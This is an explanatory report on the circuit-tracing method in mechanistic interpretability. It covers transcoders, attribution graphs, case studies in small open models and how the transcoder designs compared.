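# The Circuits Research Landscape: a joint interpretability report by five organizations

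## What the report is and how circuit tracing works

*The Circuits Research Landscape: Results and Perspectives* is a report in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain the internal steps a neural network takes to turn an input into an output. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published it in August 2025 on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models. The Landscape report repeats and extends circuit tracing, a method Anthropic introduced in March 2025 on its own models, and applies it to small models whose weights anyone can download.

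The report has 18 authors, 11 of them core contributors, from five organizations. Anthropic develops the Claude models. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, and EleutherAI is a non-profit research group that builds open models and tools. Goodfire is an interpretability company. Decode, also known as Decode Research, is one of the backers of Neuronpedia, whose creator, Johnny Lin, is an author of the report.

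*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) laid the groundwork by showing how to trace connections through the part of a language model that is hardest to interpret. Anthropic then published two papers on 27 March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) set out the full method and tested it mainly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used the method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced public code on 29 May, and *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced the joint report on 6 August.

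The Landscape report shares four co-authors with the March papers. Its co-authors also include Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, and the two Anthropic fellows who wrote the public code. Its replications are therefore joint work with the method's inventors and provide weaker confirmation than an outside group's would.

### Why researchers looked for something other than neurons

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP then processes each position separately, using hidden units called neurons. Both parts read from the residual stream, a running list of numbers at each position, and add their results back to it.

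Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to use as units of study even though they seem the natural choice. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model spreads each concept over many neurons because it has more concepts to represent than neurons. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) add in *circuit-tracer* that neurons' activations are often non-zero, so it is hard in practice to tell when a neuron is actively firing. Circuit tracing grew out of this view of neurons, although later work such as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) has found them more usable than it implies.

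### Transcoders

A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP layer. It learns to reproduce the layer's output from the layer's input, using units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. In symbols, with *h* for the input:

*z* = *f*(*W*enc *h* + *b*enc), and output ≈ *W*dec *z* + *b*dec

The encoder *W*enc compares the input with a direction for each feature. The function *f* sets most of the results to zero, and the remaining values, *z*, are the feature activations. The decoder *W*dec holds an output direction for each feature. The transcoder scales each output direction by its feature's activation and adds them up. Training reduces the gap between this sum and the true output while keeping the number of active features low, either with a penalty or with a fixed limit. Training does not change the language model. There are many more features than entries in the input vector,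 often by a factor of 32 or more according to Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, which leaves room for each feature to represent one thing.

People label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the output tokens it makes more likely. Dunefsky and colleagues found one in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model, that responded most to fragments such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", the endings of Polish and other European surnames. They also compared transcoder features with features from a sparse autoencoder, an older tool that reconstructs a set of activations from those same activations. They judged 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the sparse autoencoder features.

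The argument for transcoders is that they simplify the connections between features. Two sparse autoencoder features in different layers still have an MLP layer between them, and its thousands of nonlinear neurons make the strength of their connection depend on the input. A transcoder replaces that layer, so the direct connection between two transcoder features at the same token position is a fixed number that researchers can compute from the weights.

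Transcoders come in two main forms. In a per-layer transcoder (PLT), each feature writes only to the output of its own layer. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For example, the reconstruction at layer 5 is the sum of contributions from features in layers 1 to 5.

Models often repeat and amplify the same information over many layers, and the cross-layer form shortens the resulting chains that a reader has to follow. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that PLTs produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1. But if the original model does pass the information along step by step, the CLT hides those steps and misrepresents the mechanism, even when its output is correct.

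### The replacement model

Replacing all the MLP layers with transcoders gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues measured how often its most likely next token matched the original model's. With their largest CLT for the 18-layer model, which had 10 million features, the two matched on 50% of prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement that differs half the time is a poor basis for claims about the original, and small errors in early layers grow as they pass through later ones.

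The method therefore works with a corrected version, built afresh for each prompt and called the local replacement model. The researchers run the original model on the prompt and make two changes to the replacement:

- They add an error term at every layer and position, equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction.
- They freeze the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) and the normalization factors (which rescale the numbers between steps) at the values the original model used.

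After the first change, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. The change guarantees this, so the match isn't evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way. The second change removes the remaining nonlinear steps between features, so every direct effect of one feature on another becomes a simple multiplication.

Freezing attention hides part of the computation, as an example from the March paper shows. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The trace shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the later one, but not how the model located the earlier one, presumably by finding the word that had followed "Aunt" before. That missing step is the only interesting part of the computation. Extensions have since appeared, including one that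 *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced on Neuronpedia in April 2026.

### Attribution graphs

A trace produces an attribution graph for one prompt. The graph has four kinds of node: input tokens, active features, error nodes, and candidate output tokens. Each error node represents one of the error terms above, has no incoming edges, and cannot be interpreted.

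An edge from a source feature to a target has the weight

edge = activation of the source × virtual weight from source to target

For two PLT features at the same token position, the virtual weight is the dot product of the source's decoder direction and the target's encoder direction. It measures how closely what the source writes aligns with what the target detects. For a CLT source feature, the calculation sums everything the feature writes before the target's layer. If the source and target are at different positions, it also includes the paths through the frozen attention.

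Another of Anthropic's prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Suppose, using invented numbers, that a feature for the word "Digital" has an activation of 2.0 and a virtual weight of 0.3 to a "say D" feature. The edge between them is then 2.0 × 0.3 = 0.6. If two other nodes contribute 0.2 and −0.1, the total is 0.7, which is exactly the "say D" feature's value before its threshold applies.

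Computing the edges takes one backward pass through the model for each target node. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) limited this computation to the 7,500 most influential features per prompt. It took between a few seconds and a minute or two, depending on the size of the model.

### The replacement score

Error nodes stand for the parts of the model's computation that an explanation leaves out. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens rather than error nodes. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write out the calculation in *Cross-Layer TopK*, following Ameisen and colleagues. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges so that those entering each node add up to 1. They then multiply the edges along each path to the output and add up the products. If *A* is the matrix of rescaled edges,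 the sum *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … gives the total influence of each node on every other. Only input tokens and error nodes have no edges coming in, so every path starts at one or the other, and their shares of the influence on the output add up to 1.

For example, suppose 80% of the influence on an output comes from one feature and 20% comes directly from an error node. Of the influence on that feature, 87.5% comes from input tokens and 12.5% from a second error node. The tokens' share of the influence on the output is 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7, and the error nodes' share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3, so the replacement score is 0.7.

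On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues reported a score of 0.61 for their CLT and 0.37 for PLTs with the same number of features. The completeness scores, which are based only on the inputs to each node and include partial credit, were almost equal at 0.80 and 0.78.

A high score is easy to obtain. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that a model's own complete MLP layers score 1.0 because they leave no error, but the resulting graph contains every neuron. The score should therefore be read together with L0, the average number of features active per token. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had an L0 of 88, and the largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an L0 of 235.

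### Pruning, grouping and steering

Even with so few active features, a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning removes those with little influence. The default settings in the March paper keep the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the nodes by a factor of 10 and the edges by a factor of 500. Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. For one acronym prompt, moving from a strict setting to a looser one raised the number of nodes from 55 to 236 and the completeness score from 0.70 to 0.87. When the Landscape report scores pruned graphs, it adds the contribution of each deleted feature to the error node at the same layer and position, so deleting features cannot improve the score.

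A researcher then groups the remaining features by hand. In the "DAG" example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the fact that the word starts with D matters for this prompt, so the three become one supernode. Anthropic's team tried automatic clustering but found no version that covered the groupings they needed. Two people could reasonably draw different diagrams from the same graph, so Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before running any tests.

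Researchers test a graph by steering, which means raising or lowering a feature's activation in the original model to see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, suppressing the features for a first number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as it would for 9 + 9. This fits a graph with separate pathways for the last digit and for the rough size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 matched this pattern less closely, since the model answered 91 and the same logic would give 92.

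Steering is weaker evidence than it may appear. Ameisen and colleagues point out that their procedure nearly guarantees that the direct effect of one feature on the next will match the prediction, because it uses the same fixed weights as the graph. The effects further along the chain, and above all on the model's output, are the real test. They also often had to push features to negative values, not just switch them off, before the output changed much. A broader check was more reassuring. When they switched off every feature in turn over 20 prompts, the effect on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph, though predictions became much less accurate many layers downstream.

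### Hypotheses first, then experiments

These limits explain the role the Landscape report gives attribution graphs. The report divides methods for studying a model's internals into "unsupervised" ones, which produce hypotheses, and "supervised" ones, which test a particular hypothesis. Attribution graphs are unsupervised in this sense. A researcher who does not yet know what to look for can use them to find a candidate mechanism, then check it by steering or with a probe, a simple classifier that tests whether a model's activations encode a given concept.

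The report explains the division with a comparison to biology. The mechanisms inside a language model emerge from training rather than design, much as those of living things emerge from evolution. Naturalists carefully catalogued finch beaks before there was a theory to explain them, and graphs are meant to supply that kind of observation. Biologists also work at different levels, such as molecules, organs and ecosystems, and the report predicts that interpretability will need a similar mix of methods. These include simply observing how models behave, which is how researchers discovered many of the phenomena they now want to explain.

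The report therefore recommends that interpretability researchers, who have spent much of their effort on "building microscopes", do more "biology". This means using the existing tools to answer practical questions about models and letting that experience guide the next tools. The main evidence it gives that the existing tools are ready is the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

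## What circuit tracing found in small open models

The Landscape report's case studies cover open models including GPT-2 Small, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Google's Gemma-2-2B, which have between about 0.1 and 2.6 billion parameters. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the studies replicated many of the original findings on Claude 3.5 Haiku, though some parts of the graphs were uninterpretable and others were missing.

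### From Dallas to Austin

The best-studied case is a two-step question. To complete "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", a model can work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it can use a memorized link between Dallas and Austin. Both routes give the same answer, so the answer doesn't reveal which one the model took. In the graph for Gemma-2-2B, Lindsey and colleagues found "Texas" features leading to "say Austin" features, which make the token "Austin" more likely. They also found shortcut paths leading directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both routes.

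Lin tested the two-step route by steering the same model on the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is":

- Suppressing the "capital" features changed the answer to Texas.
- Suppressing the "Texas" features changed it to Albany, the capital of New York.
- Adding a California feature changed it to Sacramento.

When steering removes "capital", the model still outputs the right state, and when it removes "Texas", the model still outputs a state capital. These wrong answers are what one would expect if the model handles the state and the request for a capital separately. If steering had simply damaged the model, an unrelated word would have been more likely.

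Hanna and colleagues ran a similar test and published the settings. They took California features from the graph for the same question about Oakland, set them to 10 times their original value, and multiplied the Texas features by −4. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30%.

Lin calls the steering results strong evidence but not proof. The hypothesized single chain from Dallas through Texas and "capital" to Austin passed the tests even though it left out the shortcut that appeared with almost the same prompt, so passing does not show that a diagram is complete. Transcoder features also never take negative values in normal use, so multiplying one by −4 puts the model in a state that no prompt would produce. The tests show that the model can turn a state into its capital, but not how much of its normal answer comes about that way.

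In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) tested on Gemma-2-2B whether other features would have worked just as well. (Gonçalo Paulo also co-wrote the Landscape report.) They asked the same question about each of the other 49 states and tried to change the answer to Austin by suppressing features for the original state and boosting features from the Dallas graph. This worked for 38 of the 49 states with the Dallas features that people had labeled by hand, and for none with random features matched for number and layer. Choosing the features with the most influence in the graph, regardless of their meaning, worked for at most 6.

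In three of the four subject areas that Birardi and Paulo tested, steering random features suppressed the original answer even more than steering the labeled ones did. Suppressing "Austin" is therefore weak evidence for a circuit, much weaker than getting the model to answer "Sacramento" instead.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found the two-step pattern in a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, by tracing neurons directly instead of using transcoders. Switching off a group of neurons for capital cities changed the answer from Austin to Texas, which had a probability of 93%. Switching off a "Dallas Texas" group had less effect. Austin fell from 97% to 53% but remained the top answer, followed by Oklahoma at 22%. The model may have had another route to Austin, or the group may have missed some of the relevant neurons.

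### Language, grammar and spelling

Hanna and colleagues reproduced a second Haiku finding on Gemma-2-2B. Given "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" (Spanish for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays"), the model had separate features for basketball and for Spanish. It normally continued "baloncesto en la NBA". When the researchers set the Spanish features to −2 times their usual value, the model continued in English but still wrote about basketball ("basket for the Boston Celtics"), as the graph predicted.

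Lindsey and colleagues summarize work by Michael Hanna and Aaron Mueller on how Llama-3.2-1B handles grammatically ambiguous fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file". Here "the file" is the object of "changed" if the sentence continues with a comma and "he was arrested", but the subject of a new clause if it continues with "was discarded". The graphs contained features for "this token ends a clause" and "this token is a sentence's subject". Steering these features changed how the model continued the fragment, so the model uses them to choose between the readings.

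Models also have features for the letters in a word, such as "begins with the letter A" or "contains the letter i". These features are most common where spelling or sound matters, as in acronyms and rhymes, but they often match the task only loosely. To find a rhyme for "bent", models seem to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with others for the "-ent" rhyme itself. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model combines several rough rules or the transcoder had split one rule into several features.

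Hanna and Ameisen later found something similar in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, where one feature represents the vowel of a rhyme and another its final consonant. This makes it less likely that the earlier result was a quirk of one model. But they also used transcoders, so their finding does not rule out feature splitting.

### Greater-than in GPT-2

For one task, researchers could compare the graph with an existing explanation of the mechanism. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small tends to continue with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien explained this in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023). They found MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones, and the cutoff moves with the starting year.

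Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes the same task through a CLT with about 590,000 features. The researchers made a graph for the 1711 prompt and picked out the features with the most direct influence on the ten likeliest answers. They then changed the starting year across about 100 versions of the prompt and measured which endings each feature promoted. The features included:

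- a general preference for large numbers, especially those above 60, largely regardless of the starting year
- a feature that contributed only for starting years from 1706 to 1714, and promoted endings between about 10 and 30
- a feature that contributed only when the starting year was 1711
- a feature that promoted small numbers, which works against the task.

The strangest feature was a parity detector, which promoted even endings when the starting year was odd. The task does not require an even number, yet this feature ranked sixth out of 146 for its influence on the answer "20". In ordinary text, it responded most strongly just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons" and "right or wrong". Goodfire suggests that it represents opposites in general, with odd and even as one example.

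These results are messier than the earlier ones. The neurons found in 2023 each follow the comparison across a wide range of years, while many of the CLT features are either blunt preferences or special cases. The earlier account may still be right, since Hanna, Liu and Variengien chose their neurons using many prompts, whereas Goodfire chose its features using one. Lindsey and colleagues think the narrow features probably arise because training rewards transcoders for using few features at a time.

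The descriptions of individual features are also tentative. They are based on example texts and calculations of each feature's effect in isolation, not on steering, and the two kinds of evidence sometimes conflict. For example, the large-number feature appears to respond to the largest year in a list in its example texts, but its calculated effects show little sign of such a comparison.

### Less to find than in Claude 3.5 Haiku

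Lindsey and colleagues say that the mechanisms in small models were often less "exciting" than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Rhyming poetry is one example. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku had features for "rabbit" active at the line break, before it wrote the second line. When Anthropic's researchers added a different word at that point, the new line ended with it in 70% of 25 poems. They took this as evidence that Haiku plans its rhymes.

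Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They found a simple form of it in sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. Features for "accountant" were already active before the article, and switching them off made "an" less likely. Only the 14-billion-parameter model handled such sentences reliably. In rhyming couplets, steering the larger models towards a new rhyme worked about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did, so the models showed little sign of composing the line to fit its ending.

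In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested still smaller models, with up to 2.6 billion parameters, and did not find a plan at the line break. Adding a word there did not redirect the rhyme. It made the model start the next line with that word, in 703 of 720 lines in one version of the test on Gemma-2-2B. Jacopin then replaced the model's entire internal state at the line break with the state from a poem that needed a different rhyme. This method uses no transcoder, so missing features could not explain a failure. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced.

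These findings do not refute the Haiku result, because the open models are far smaller and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increases with model size. But nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the original experiment, because both Haiku and its transcoder are private. Jacopin also points out that the published account of the poetry test does not give the steering strength. The open replications support the method and simple findings such as the Dallas circuit, but the most striking claims about Haiku still depend on Anthropic's own evidence.

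### One prompt at a time

A graph explains one answer to one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues compare it to an "execution trace", the record of a single run of a program. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. To find the general method, a researcher has to compare many related prompts, and reading a single graph can take an experienced person about two hours.

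Two later projects automate part of it. In probe prompting, Birardi and Paulo run every feature in a graph on four or five related prompts. A feature that always responds to "Texas" gets that name, while one that responds just before the word "capital" is named "say capital". Fixed rules then group features with the same role and name. For the Dallas prompt, this put 458 features into eight groups, while the human version put 21 features into five. When Birardi and Paulo repeated the test of changing the answer to Austin, the automatic groups worked for 40 of 49 states, about the same as the human ones. Results varied by subject. Swaps between characters in books succeeded 78% of the time, but swaps between paintings succeeded only 19% of the time. Birardi and Paulo set the rules by trial and error and tested only questions that need two steps of factual recall.

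In ADAG, Arora and colleagues calculate how much each input token contributes to a neuron's activity and how much the neuron contributes to each possible answer. They group neurons that are similar on both measures, averaged over a set of prompts. One language model then writes a description of each group, and another tries to predict the group's behavior from the description alone. On the Dallas circuit, the automatic descriptions of what activates a group scored about the same as an expert's (0.77 against 0.78). The automatic descriptions of a group's effect on the output scored higher than the expert's (0.81 against 0.65).

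Arora and colleagues also used ADAG to study a prompt that sometimes leads Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous advice about taking pills. With no neurons switched off, 28% of the answers were harmful. Switching off one group of 13 neurons raised the harmful share to 88%, although more of the answers became incoherent. Switching off either of two other groups reduced the harmful share to zero. This work is closer to practical use than any of the Landscape report's case studies.

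Neither project produces a general algorithm. ADAG's users still choose the number of groups by hand, and Hanna and colleagues say that combining several circuits into one account of a task is an unsolved problem. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still classed circuit tracing as a method that applies to individual prompts and depends on the quality of the features.

### Geometry, errors and attention

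Transcoders can also "shatter" the geometry of a model's representations. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) presents evidence that models place numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of rotation. Instead of a helix, an attribution graph of the same task contains separate features for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, like entries in a lookup table.

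Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which rewards a transcoder for keeping information but not for keeping the distances and directions between numbers. The transcoder can give the right output for every prompt while obscuring the rule that connects the prompts. A reader of the graph might wrongly conclude that the model has memorized its sums. The narrow features in the greater-than study may have the same cause. Automatic grouping does not solve this because it only sorts the units the trace provides. Lindsey and colleagues suggest training new kinds of replacement models that capture the geometry directly.

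A more basic failure occurs when too much of the influence on an answer comes from error nodes, which block the trace. Lindsey and colleagues report that this happens "in many cases", but do not say how many. Tracing neurons directly, as in ADAG, avoids the problem because it introduces no reconstruction error.

Attention is the other large gap, because standard graphs take the attention patterns as given. In August 2025 Lindsey and colleagues noted a proposed extension that nobody had yet reproduced on open models. *Bridging the Attention Gap* (Shu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), from the research group OpenMOSS, has since proposed "complete replacement models", which replace attention as well as the MLP layers. According to Arora and colleagues, people still had to group the features in these graphs largely by hand.

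### The dead salmon objection

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many interpretability methods give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper compares this to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and found brain regions that seemed to respond. They had deliberately used a common analysis that did not correct for the number of regions tested.

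Some of the examples use methods closely related to circuit tracing. Sparse autoencoders, an older method related to transcoders, have produced features that look interpretable from language models with random weights. Exhaustive studies of very small networks have found many incompatible circuits for the same behavior. A sensible label on a feature therefore does not prove that the model learned the concept, and a convincing circuit may be one of several that fit the behavior.

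*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends several checks:

- Run the same analysis on copies of the model with random weights. With 20 copies, a real result that beats them all passes the usual 5% test of significance.
- Shuffle the labels or inputs and see whether the finding disappears.
- Repeat the analysis with different prompts, data and settings, and report how much the explanation changes.
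- Work out whether the evidence points to a single explanation. If it does not, report all those that fit.

The Landscape report's case studies include none of these checks, but some later studies ran similar ones. When Jacopin steered the trained Gemma-2-2B at the last token, the probability of the chosen rhyme word rose by a factor of almost 10 million, from near zero to 48%. In copies with random or shuffled weights, it rose by a factor of at most 99, so the size of the effect is evidence about rhyming. Its position is only weak evidence, because random features in the trained model also had their greatest effect at the last token.

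These controls test steering, but not how people interpret the graphs. To test that, researchers could train transcoders on a randomized copy of a model and trace the same prompts in both models. People would then label the graphs without knowing which model each came from. If they found equally convincing circuits in both models, their labels would be weak evidence of how the original model works.

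*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work that only generates hypotheses, which is the role the Landscape report gives to attribution graphs. The exemption does not cover the conclusion that Gemma-2-2B actually reaches the answer "Austin" by way of Texas. A comparison with random weights cannot settle that question alone, because the trained model may have two routes, one through Texas and a shortcut that skips it, each enough to produce the answer. To separate them, researchers would need to block each route in turn, then both together, and compare the results.

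## How the transcoder designs compared

The error nodes and oddly narrow features in these case studies may come from the transcoders rather than the models. Lindsey and colleagues trained many transcoders on the same model and scored them the same way to find out which designs leave the least of the model's computation unexplained.

### Design of the experiment

The model was GPT-2 Small, and each transcoder was trained on 100 million tokens of text. Lindsey and colleagues varied the function that determines which features are active, the use of skip connections, and the sharing of weights between layers. They made attribution graphs for 260 prompts and plotted the replacement score before pruning against L0. GPT-2's internal values are unusually large at the first token of a text, which distorts the scores, so the researchers put an end-of-text marker before each prompt and left it out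 of the graph.

A design can score better simply because it is bigger, so the researchers gave the designs roughly equal numbers of parameters. A PLT feature has two vectors, an encoder and a decoder. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, so adding one feature to every layer adds 24 vectors. A CLT feature needs a separate decoder for its own layer and for each later one. That makes 12 decoders for a feature in the first layer, 11 in the second, and so on down to 1, for a total of 78. With the 12 encoders, one extra feature per layer costs 90 vectors. Each vector holds 768 numbers. Taking the published widths as features per layer, the totals are:

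| Design | Features per layer | Vectors for one feature per layer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLT | 131,072 (2¹⁷) | 24 | 2.4 billion |
| CLT | 32,768 (2¹⁵) | 90 | 2.3 billion |
| Incremental CLT | 98,304 (3 × 2¹⁵) | 24 | 1.8 billion |

The PLT had four times as many features as the CLT for about the same number of parameters. The incremental CLT, a variant described below that takes less compute, was about a fifth smaller than the CLT, which may have put it at a slight disadvantage.

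### CLTs scored higher than PLTs

CLTs generally had higher replacement scores than PLTs at the same L0. This held in the range that matters for reading graphs, a few hundred active features per token or fewer. Lindsey and colleagues add that the PLTs were not dramatically worse. CLTs also did better in a second run on Llama-3.2-1B, so the result is not specific to GPT-2.

The choice of activation function mattered less. The researchers tried three:

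- ReLU sets negative values to zero and keeps the rest.
- JumpReLU sets everything below a learned threshold to zero.
- TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest values.

All three worked, and JumpReLU gave the best CLTs. But JumpReLU and ReLU need careful tuning, because the penalty that keeps features sparse interacts with the learning rate and other settings. A bad combination leaves many "dead" features, which never activate. TopK is easier to use because the researcher sets the number of active features directly, but it also produces dead features. An extra training term can revive them, though Lindsey and colleagues warn that the revived features may contribute nothing useful.

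### Skip connections

A skip connection adds a direct linear path from a transcoder's input to its output. With *h* for the input and *z* for the feature activations, as before:

output ≈ *W*dec *z* + *b*dec + *W*skip *h*

The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* explains that an MLP layer may behave partly like a linear function, and that a separate term can capture that part without using up features. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) had reported that skip transcoders offered a better trade-off between interpretable features and accurate predictions.

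Skip connections also offered a possible way to give PLTs the advantages of CLTs with less compute. A feature in layer 3 of a PLT writes only to the output of layer 3. But if layers 4 and 5 have skip connections, each passes on a transformed copy of what the feature wrote. The feature then affects later MLP outputs, as a CLT feature does, but indirectly.

On GPT-2, skip PLTs had a lower reconstruction error than ordinary PLTs at the same L0, but their replacement scores were generally no better, and often worse, except when very few features were active. Lindsey and colleagues think this is because the skip connections also pass on the errors of earlier layers. As a made-up example, suppose a skip connection supplies 10 units of a layer's output, of which 7 trace back to tokens and earlier features and 3 to earlier error nodes. All 10 units count as explained when measuring reconstruction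 error, but only 7 count towards the replacement score.

On Llama-3.2-1B, adding skip connections again gave a lower replacement score for a given reconstruction error, but it reduced the reconstruction error enough to be worthwhile overall. Transcoders with skip connections still did not match CLTs.

Later advice from Google DeepMind, one of the participating organizations, is more favorable to skip connections. In December 2025, it released Gemma Scope 2, a set of sparse autoencoders and transcoders for its Gemma 3 models (Google DeepMind, 2025). The set includes transcoders with and without skip connections for every layer of models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* calls the skip connections "strictly beneficial" and recommends them for attribution graphs. The announcement does not name the measure behind this judgment, which matters because two measures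 produced opposite results in the GPT-2 experiment. But the Llama and Gemma results both favor skip connections, and GPT-2 is a much older model, so someone working on a recent model has good reason to try them.

The results also do not explain why CLTs do better. One hypothesis is that their extra decoders capture the linear part of later MLP layers. Lindsey and colleagues point out that if this were the reason, skip connections should work about as well, but they do not.

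### Sharing weights between layers

The incremental CLT was another attempt to reduce the computation CLTs need. In an ordinary CLT, layer 5 has separate decoders for features from each of layers 1 to 5. In an incremental CLT, these features share one set of decoders. The model adds up the activations of matching features across the five layers and passes the sum through that set. This takes about as much computation as a PLT with the same number of features.

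Incremental CLTs performed about as well as PLTs of similar size, and so worse than full CLTs. With a skip connection added, they performed about as well as full CLTs. Lindsey and colleagues were still investigating this result, but the version with the skip connection is the most promising of the less compute-intensive designs they tried. Another design, in which each feature used the same decoder at every layer, needed extra scaling factors to work well and did no better.

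### Training for more features than the graph needs

A researcher can make a graph smaller either by training a sparser transcoder or by pruning the graph afterwards. To compare these methods, Lindsey and colleagues took transcoders of the same design but different L0 values and pruned their graphs by different amounts. For a given final size, combining the two methods gave the best scores. They advise training a transcoder with an L0 about 5 to 10 times the number of features per token intended for the final graph, then pruning down to that number. For a graph with 20 features per token, the transcoder should have an L0 of 100 to 200.

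A likely reason is that pruning can depend on the prompt. A feature for the word "digital" may matter a lot for an acronym and very little for a question about state capitals. Pruning can keep it in the acronym graph and remove it from the state capital graph, whereas a strict limit during training may prevent the transcoder from learning or using it at all. Pruning too much also worsens the score, which counts the contribution of every deleted feature as error.

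### When better predictions did not give better graphs

Lindsey and colleagues also tried to improve finished transcoders by training them further with a new goal (finetuning). They put all the transcoders into GPT-2 at once, without error terms, and trained them to match both the original model's predictions and its MLP outputs. They measured how closely the predictions matched using KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability.

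For a PLT with skip connections, the results were:

| Measure | Before | After | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.33 | 0.20 | lower |
| Share of MLP output left unexplained | 0.226 | 0.23 | lower |
| Replacement score | 0.723 | 0.705 | higher |

The replacement model's predictions moved much closer to the original model's, but the graphs got slightly worse. The small drop in the replacement score shows that this kind of finetuning failed to help, not that it does real harm. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that weighting the reconstruction error more heavily, or using a different form of joint training, might work better.

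One possible explanation is that later transcoders learn to correct the mistakes of earlier ones. This would improve the final prediction without making any single transcoder match its MLP layer more closely. These corrections don't help an attribution graph, because its error terms already restore the true output of every MLP layer.

The best design therefore depends on the measure. Skip connections improve the reconstruction error, finetuning improves the KL divergence, and CLTs have the best replacement scores. For circuit tracing, the replacement score is the most relevant because it measures the graph researchers will read, although it is biased toward short paths.

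If 10% of the influence on every node comes from error nodes, a two-step path keeps 81% (0.9 × 0.9) of its influence free of error, while a seven-step path keeps only 48%. A CLT can therefore raise the replacement score by shortening a seven-step path to two steps, without describing any step more accurately. This would explain why the CLT and the PLTs in Anthropic's "telephone" example had similar completeness scores but very different replacement scores.

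If the original model works in seven steps, the longer graph is more accurate despite its lower score. The replacement score also does not measure whether people have labeled the features correctly or whether steering would confirm the graph, and the comparison of designs did not test either. The comparison's results are a good reason to choose a CLT when error nodes block a trace, but they are not evidence that CLT graphs are closer to how the model works.

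### Who can afford to train a CLT

The number of decoders in a CLT grows with the square of the number of layers. With one feature per layer, doubling the depth from 12 layers to 24 raises the number from 78 to 300. A researcher can train a PLT one layer at a time, but all the layers of a CLT have to train together, so the whole CLT must fit in memory along with the optimizer's state for each parameter. Lindsey and colleagues note that larger CLTs soon outgrow a single machine with eight GPUs, and that slow connections between machines can then severely delay training.

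Saving the activations for a billion tokens from every layer of a one-billion-parameter Llama model would take more than 130 terabytes. Activations are usually saved so that the tokens can be shuffled before training, but the researchers found that training without shuffling had little effect on the final result. A small group can therefore compute the activations during training instead of storing them.

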